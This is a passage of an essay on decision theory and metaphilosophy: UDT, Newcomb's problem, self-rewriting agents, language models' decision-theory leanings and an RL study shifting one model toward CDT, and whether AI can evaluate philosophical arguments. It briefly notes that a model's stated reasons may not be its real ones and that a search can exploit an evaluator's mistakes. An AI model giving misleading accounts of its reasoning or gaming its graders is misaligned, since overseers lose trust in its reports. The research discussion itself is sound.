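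Cases like these underlie Dai's claim in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that a highly intelligent machine built to maximize expected utility could not see that Bayesian updating is wrong in some situations. He also claimed that a machine with a fixed prior could not see that the prior was wrong. He listed people's suspicion of both as recent philosophical progress, following the first studies of gambles and the later ideas of expected value, subjective probability and the universal prior.

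One commenter answered that updating is always right, and that the only open question is how to approximate it. They also asked what it could mean for a Bayesian agent to realize that its prior is wrong, when the prior fixes how its beliefs change. Another commenter thought that a lot of experience would make the starting prior irrelevant, unless that prior was completely crazy.

More experience doesn't help in the coin case, where the agent's beliefs are already correct. The commenter who defended updating is also right about belief, since an agent that pays knows that the coin landed tails. Under UDT, however, the agent doesn't use those updated probabilities to choose its action. Dai's claim also needs a qualification. Before the toss, the updating agent would calculate that being a payer is worth $4,950, so it can see what its own rule will cost, but only in advance.

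### Letting the agent rewrite its own rule

This suggests a mechanical way to settle, without argument, whether updating is a mistake. An agent with access to its own program could replace its decision rule whenever another rule has higher expected utility. Before the toss, the updating agent would install a rule that makes it pay, and it would give up any amount below $4,950 for the chance to do so.

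The agent won't rewrite its rule to make itself pay if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, because by then it expects the rewrite to lose $100.

Newcomb's problem is worse for a causal agent that can rewrite its own program. Suppose the agent reviews its program on Monday. It expects to gain by becoming a one-boxer for predictors who will examine the program from Tuesday on, because the rewrite causes them to fill the box. But a predictor who copied the program on Sunday has already filled the box or left it empty, and by causal reasoning nothing done on Monday can change that. So the agent rewrites itself to take one box from predictors who examined it after the rewrite, and both boxes from everyone who examined it before. It still averages $11,000 against the Sunday predictor, and it will never correct this because its own decision rule doesn't count taking both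 boxes there as a mistake.

If a decision rule recommends keeping itself, that is weak evidence that the rule is right. An agent that always picks the first option on a list will keep that rule as long as "keep the present rule" comes first. Self-revision removes whatever the current rule counts as a fault. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what counts as a fault, so agents that follow their theories would still disagree after unlimited self-improvement.

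Dai discussed the problem in July 2019 in *On the purposes of decision theory research*. A commenter had asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove flaws from its decision theory if people could not first verify that the theory had none. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that such a definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can search for flaws indefinitely without ruling out that some remain.

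He was more hopeful about metaphilosophy. He guessed that the correct way of doing philosophy has a larger "basin of attraction" than the correct decision theory, meaning that a reasoner could start further from it and still correct itself towards it. His evidence was that people plausibly start with a way of doing philosophy that would correct itself like this, but clearly don't start with such a decision theory. This is weak evidence because it depends on the assumption that human philosophy is heading towards something correct. But his guess explains why he would rather have a superhuman AI use its computing power to do philosophy, including searching for better decision theories, than to carry out any decision theory people have now.

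### Why study decision theory without expecting to solve it?

Dai said that he wrote the 2019 post to explain why decision theory still interested him even though he was not optimistic about solving it definitively. *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?* quotes three of his reasons. The research might show how AI systems could fail through flawed decision procedures. It bears on puzzles such as free will and uncertainty about mathematics. It is also a test case for metaphilosophy, because if people can make real progress in decision theory, one can ask what thinking produced it.

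He also found decision theory more tractable than questions such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. A decision theory has to handle many problem cases at once, which makes real progress easier to recognize. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this view.

By September 2023 he had become less confident, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was really not sure UDT was even on the right track. He listed seven problems, most of them far from solved. One of them makes UDT less exact than it looks in the coin case. The formula requires a value for what happens under every policy, including those the agent won't follow. If the agent is a fixed program that in fact pays, then "this program refuses" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic any statement that begins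 "if this program refuses" is true, whatever follows. Someone has to define what would happen if the program refused, and nobody has found a definition that reliably leads to sensible decisions. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out how its choices correlate with those of similar agents, which people can't do.

Another problem is that UDT places values on whole worlds, which leaves no room for caring about oneself in particular. Suppose a machine is about to copy a woman exactly and give a prize to one of the two resulting people. Beforehand she may not mind which of them gets it, but afterwards each will want it for herself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no such self-centred values, but people seem to have them. UDT also treats disputes about how likely one is to be a particular observer as differences in preference, and Dai asked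 where such preferences would come from.

The remaining problems arise when agents interact. Agents that can predict each other may each gain by committing to a threat first, which gives them a reason to commit before they have thought things through. Dai also described a population in which most agents follow UDT or a similar theory, a few follow CDT, and no one can tell them apart. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose 99% of the agents are updateless and cooperate because most partners reason as they do. They average 0.98 points, while the CDT agents defect and average 1.98. This result should trouble anyone who would settle Newcomb's problem by comparing how well each kind of agent does.

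This bears on the dispute in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* over whether going up a level makes a problem easier. Dai gives the example of a machine that handles decisions its designer doesn't understand. The example works if the machine plans delivery routes, because everyone agrees on what a good plan is. In Newcomb's problem, the designer has to choose between CDT and EDT before the machine can decide anything, and the machine then reproduces that choice.

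In 2019 Dai offered another comparison, pointing out that looking for a factoring algorithm is much easier than factoring a large number by hand. But anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors together, and decision theory has no such check. The history of UDT better fits the rival view that general "generators" emerge from work on many particular problems, since Dai started from a list of separate puzzles and found that choosing policies dealt with several of them together.

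Another commenter compared building an AI to solve a hard philosophical problem to passing a hot potato from the right hand to the left. To make the AI safe, its builders would need to specify human values, which might require the very answer they wanted from the AI. Dai didn't claim to have a solution, but he thought that if people do build superintelligent AI, it will have to do philosophy for them, because otherwise philosophy would fall disastrously behind everything else.

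### How language models answer

Language models make some of these puzzles practical. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and a copy predicts the original very well. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions, now called DTBench, that tests how models reason about such situations. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 attitude questions with no correct answer. A capability question might ask what a given theory implies in some case, while an attitude question might ask whether to take one box or two. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* summarizes the main 2024 finding, that models that scored higher on the capability questions, and on general benchmarks, were more likely to take one box.

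The capability questions can now measure little further progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. The index excludes the attitude questions.

Tests of models' attitudes mostly show a leaning towards EDT. In June 2025, every model tested for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* took one box, as EDT recommends. The early-2026 follow-up, the "Smoking Thirder" post, added a case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. CDT recommends smoking there, while EDT, in its simplest form, recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The models took one box and smoked, a combination that fits neither theory in its simple form. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība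 Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers to systematically varied problems, which favoured EDT 84% of the time on average. The models also answered 93.8% of evidential questions correctly but only 48.7% of causal ones, so some of that leaning may come from weak causal reasoning.

The models may have picked up one-boxing from their training text, so the 2024 correlation doesn't establish that more capable models are better at working out the right answer. A commenter on the 2025 post noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the internet forum LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey. The post also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In its pilot results, models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

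*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 paper, shows how easily such leanings change. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs given above. The model produced 16 answers to each version. The training scored each answer against the other 15 and rewarded it by how far its score exceeded the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a defector averages 1.07 points and a cooperator loses 0.07, so the training favours defection, even though each member earns 1 point if the whole group cooperates and nothing if the whole group defects.

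After 70 steps of this, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. Of its answers to the 130 attitude questions, 24 changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 tries, up from none. One reader found the shift towards CDT unsurprising but objected that the theories popular on LessWrong should probably recommend defection in this set-up too.

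The researchers chose the scoring method partly because it needed few resources and made the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. But the model's opinion changed without anyone giving it a new argument. DTBench measures how well a model can apply the theories and which one it leans towards, not which theory is right. Training on results doesn't show which is right either, because the researchers built the causal way of counting into the reward when they scored each answer against answers that were already fixed.

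## Philosophical argument itself: attempts to specify it or to train it into AI

Philosophers arrived at the formulas for induction and decision theory by arguing, and they still have to argue about the questions those formulas leave open. Nobody has a formula for philosophical argument itself, though some people have tried to write down the procedure behind it and others hope to train a model on its results.

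### Philosophy as a search for ontologies

Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is a detailed attempt to write down the procedure for doing philosophy. It won a prize in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Ruthenis thinks the core of philosophy is the search for good ontologies, here meaning ways of dividing a subject into concepts. For example, chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics has agents, resources and trades.

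A good ontology is compact, so reasoning with it takes far less effort than tracking every detail. It is accurate, meaning models using it predict well or at least have a known limit on their error. It is also comprehensive, meaning it works for nearly everything in the subject. With such an ontology, people can split a subject into parts and study each separately, which is why a physicist needs no training in psychology. The commenter who called philosophy an "asker and slicer" had a similar view, but Ruthenis adds a standard for telling good slices from bad ones.

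The theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought materials released when they burned, fails that standard. Some materials lose weight when they burn, so their phlogiston had to have weight, but metals gain weight, so theirs had to have negative weight. Chemists could fit the theory to each experiment afterwards, but it almost never predicted the result of a new one.

For a mathematical version, Ruthenis borrows the idea of natural latents from the researcher John Wentworth. Let $L_1, \dots, L_n$ be detailed facts about a system and let $H$ be a summary of it. The summary is good if, for every $i$,

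$$P(L_i \mid H, \text{all the other } L_j) \approx P(L_i \mid H).$$

In other words, someone who knows the summary learns almost nothing more about any one detail from the others. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a gear, the details are the properties of its small patches, and the summary includes its material and how fast it spins. Suppose a gear is equally likely to be steel or brass, and each patch passes a hardness test with probability 0.9 if the gear is steel and 0.1 if it is brass. Someone who doesn't know the material gives a patch a 50% chance of passing, which rises to 82% after another patch passes. Someone who knows the gear is steel gives it a 90% chance both before and after, because the material accounts for all of the correlation between the two results.

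Wentworth hypothesizes that any efficient reasoner would arrive at roughly the same summaries, because what the gear's patches have in common depends on the gear, not on the reasoner. If so, a machine's ontologies should roughly match ours. Ruthenis treats lasting disagreement, such as that among the schools of psychology, as a sign that nobody has found the right summary yet.

The equation tests a proposed summary, but it doesn't specify which details to collect, such as where the gear ends or which objects belong in a collection of trees. Ruthenis calls this an open question and suggests looking for collections that have a nontrivial summary. The equation also doesn't provide a search algorithm. Ruthenis guesses that people try divisions half at random and throw away the ones that fail, using unknown heuristics to keep the search manageable. A "summary" that lists every detail also satisfies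 the equation, but it is useless. Requiring compactness rules it out, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to make the summary more compact.

I expect the proposal to have more trouble with questions about what one ought to do. Accuracy is a standard for predictions, and causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on every prediction in Newcomb's problem while disagreeing about what to choose. The question of whether insects matter morally isn't about predictions either. Ruthenis's account fits the way philosophers founded chemistry and psychology much better than it fits most of ethics.

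### Learning the procedure from examples

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how one does both. For example, after reading Gettier's counterexamples, a philosopher may start inventing similar cases and become warier of neat definitions, though neither habit is stated in any argument.

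Dai was tempted to think that a machine could learn to evaluate arguments without much difficulty, because examples are fairly easy to get by paying people to grade arguments. He thought proposing would be much harder to learn because there is little training data, and the hidden state harder still because nobody can observe it.

A possible shortcut, then, is to train an evaluator and have a computer search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe, especially in the long run.

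Suppose a search produces a million arguments, exactly one of which is excellent. The evaluator gives top marks to that one and, wrongly, to one in 10,000 of the rest. It is right 99.99% of the time, but its top-rated arguments include about 100 bad ones and only one good one. A philosopher who thinks up ten arguments a year would hardly ever run into these mistakes. People can also learn from falling for a bad argument, whereas an evaluator that never changes will keep making the same mistakes.

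Language models can now write any number of objections to any position, and replies to those objections. It is less clear whether they propose new arguments. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) compared essays by people and by AI. The AI essays matched the human ones in structure and depth, but their claims scored 0.037 for rarity, against 0.170 for the human essays. Rarity doesn't measure quality, since many claims are rare because they are silly. A computer can also make up for a low rate of new ideas by generating more of them, provided it has a reliable way to pick out the good ones. The shortage that Dai described therefore matters less now than how reliably the arguments can be evaluated.

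The hidden state remains a problem because published philosophy mostly records the arguments that survived, and much less of what philosophers tried first and why they gave it up. A model may infer some of this from the text, but nobody can check the result against the original reasoning. Training can change a model's dispositions, as it did with Kimi K2.6, but being rewarded for certain choices is not the same as learning from an argument.

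### How well do models judge arguments?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested the evaluating part directly. They focused on questions with no accessible right answer and no accepted method, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Their idea is that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, may both accept that one objection to it is sensible and another is beside the point.

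The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short positions, in areas such as ethics, decision theory and philosophy of mind. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings. Except in some early cases, they were not shown who or what had written each critique. They scored each critique on how central the point it attacked was, how strongly it attacked that point, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 1.

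One of the positions claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral obligation, an "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie does have that obligation.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique objects that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrongly rated the first critique highly, giving it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

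Cooper and colleagues found that models with more general ability also judged the critiques better, but that letting a model "reason" before answering usually didn't help. Showing a model worked examples made it think more thoroughly and prevented some mistakes. The human standard is somewhat narrow, because the ranking of models uses the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model could also do well by recognizing style rather than assessing the arguments, since the weak critiques are disproportionately model-written and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

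Outside philosophy, AI judges have made large mistakes of this kind, in favour of machine-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews highest. An AI judge gave those reviews a score of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With a gap that size, GPT-5.2 would win practically every comparison. The same judge did moderately well at checking whether a review covered the expected papers.

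*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes a similar split over how non-obvious some research questions were. Two experts agreed with each other on 60% of a sample of 50, and two AI judges on 52%. Agreement between an expert and an AI judge was as low as 22%. The experts thought that many of the machine-written questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. Neither study covers philosophy, but both show evaluators misjudging fluent machine-written text, which is what they would have to evaluate in a search using a language model.

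The few controlled tests of AI on general philosophy measure different things. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* is probably the most direct.

 

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran blind reviews of philosophical texts by people and by AI. The AI texts improved quickly and eventually scored above the average for philosophy PhDs and professors on several dimensions. Meanwhile, the participating philosophers became more critical of AI and agreed that it lacks original insight. The researchers suspect that the grading standards are partly to blame for this mismatch, even though experts designed them. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has the impression that current models are better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students.

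*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) instead compared how strongly physicists, philosophers of science and a population of simulated respondents agreed with 30 statements. The simulated respondents' average answers differed from the philosophers' by 8.9% and from the physicists' by 8.4%, but answers varied considerably more among the people than among the simulated respondents. A model can match average opinion without being able to defend it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, introduced a benchmark with separate tasks for understanding legal philosophy and for applying it, because judges with different views of law can read the same statutes and reach different judgments.

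### Trusting models that agree

If no single evaluator is reliable, several might check each other. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophy and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning that the models had not seen. The commenter would trust the models if they kept agreeing as they improved and agreed with people who reasoned in protected conditions. They wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous.

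Dai replied that this could easily miss an error that nobody knew to test for, since all the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that people don't yet know exist. He thought it much safer to understand philosophy properly, or to put a group of excellent philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe, with no time pressure and the freedom to delegate to other reasoning processes. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify such a process with complete confidence. Dai admitted that he hadn't worked out the details, but didn't think they would be hugely difficult.

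Agreement among models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the models make their mistakes independently. If three models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on about 0.1%. If the mistakes come from the same training text, all three could be wrong together on as many as 10%. The AI judges of research questions agreed with each other far more often than with some of the experts, which suggests that shared mistakes are a concern.

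Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes two newer plans that rely on similar checks. In one, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy that is better than its own. People can often do this, since many who could never write like the philosopher Derek Parfit can see that he is good. But Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

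The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. Unlike the ladder, this plan lets the evaluator check some of the AIs' answers against the truth. Dai's reply still applies, because success on checkable questions may not carry over to questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on having the right intuitions, and that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

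### Does philosophy have a method of its own?

Shulman's plan would look more promising if philosophy worked like other inquiry. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the case that it does, based on the work of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford. In his view, philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, not through a few visionaries. He usually argues by taking the supposed differences one at a time and trying to show that each misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the other sciences, or is minor.

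If he is right, an AI that can do the work of scientists and mathematicians should also be able to do that of philosophers, and many copies could work on small problems in parallel. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai wrote in June 2023 that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two don't look very similar, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The first commenter added that science has Solomonoff induction and mathematics has logic and set theory, all far from perfect, while philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

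That is a fair challenge to Williamson, but formal theories may not be what matters most for AI. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and people still have to argue about which machine it should use. Cooper and colleagues note that models made rapid progress in mathematics and coding, where feedback is verifiable. Philosophers and mathematicians may well use similar methods, such as drawing out consequences and looking for counterexamples, but AI could still fall behind in philosophy because there is no reliable way to check the answers. Another commenter similarly argued that it is easy to get stuck in a wrong answer in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and there is no feedback from reality.

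In January 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, also connected philosophy with extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, as Dai does. Philosophers propose an analysis of a concept, try it on strange examples, and revise both the analysis and their intuitions until the two fit. But Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to do this. On a question such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, people may want AIs to extend moral concepts in a certain way because it is their own, even if they can't describe it and no fact makes it the right one. So he wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, and leaves open whether that is also correct philosophy.

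On this view, human ratings of arguments are samples of what the AI should learn, not just evidence of a hidden truth. That makes training an evaluator easier to justify, although a search for highly rated arguments could still exploit the evaluator's mistakes. It also raises the question of whose philosophy to teach, which Carlsmith compares to the question of whom an AI should be aligned with. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. This is especially hard to check in ethics because, unlike with forecasts, no later outcome shows whether a judgment was right.

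Carlsmith doesn't think people need to solve philosophy now, or even know how they would. Recognizing that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives takes no subtle philosophy, so developers could first build AIs that behave safely in such respects and then use them to work on the harder questions. His main exception is manipulation. Advanced AIs will be able to influence people in ways people don't understand, and the AIs will need a good concept of manipulation before anyone can safely rely on their help.

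Dai is less hopeful about the timing. In 2025 he wrote that solving metaphilosophy, on which protection from AI persuasion may depend, could take several decades, judging by fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Earlier, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he described four people he knew who had thought about the problem. One expected to hand it over to uploaded human minds, one had an unpublished idea but no time to write it up, one kept it in the back of their mind, and one was working on something else. In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AIs' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or only to design good institutions.

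There may be no correct method to find. The commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who suspected this still thought some philosophy was better than others. He compared it to the algorithms that train neural networks, some of which work better than others on the problems people care about, though none is best for every problem. He thought philosophers should get as much feedback from the world as they can, for example by building institutions and technology, because people make mistakes in long chains of abstract reasoning. Dai found it hard to see which philosophical questions that would clarify.

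If the commenter is right, formalizing philosophy would mean writing down a practice that people endorse, and if they wrote down the wrong one, there would be no independent standard for the machine to discover. Another reader concluded that this makes metaphilosophy more important, because an AI can't find the right method if there isn't one, so people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the questions over.
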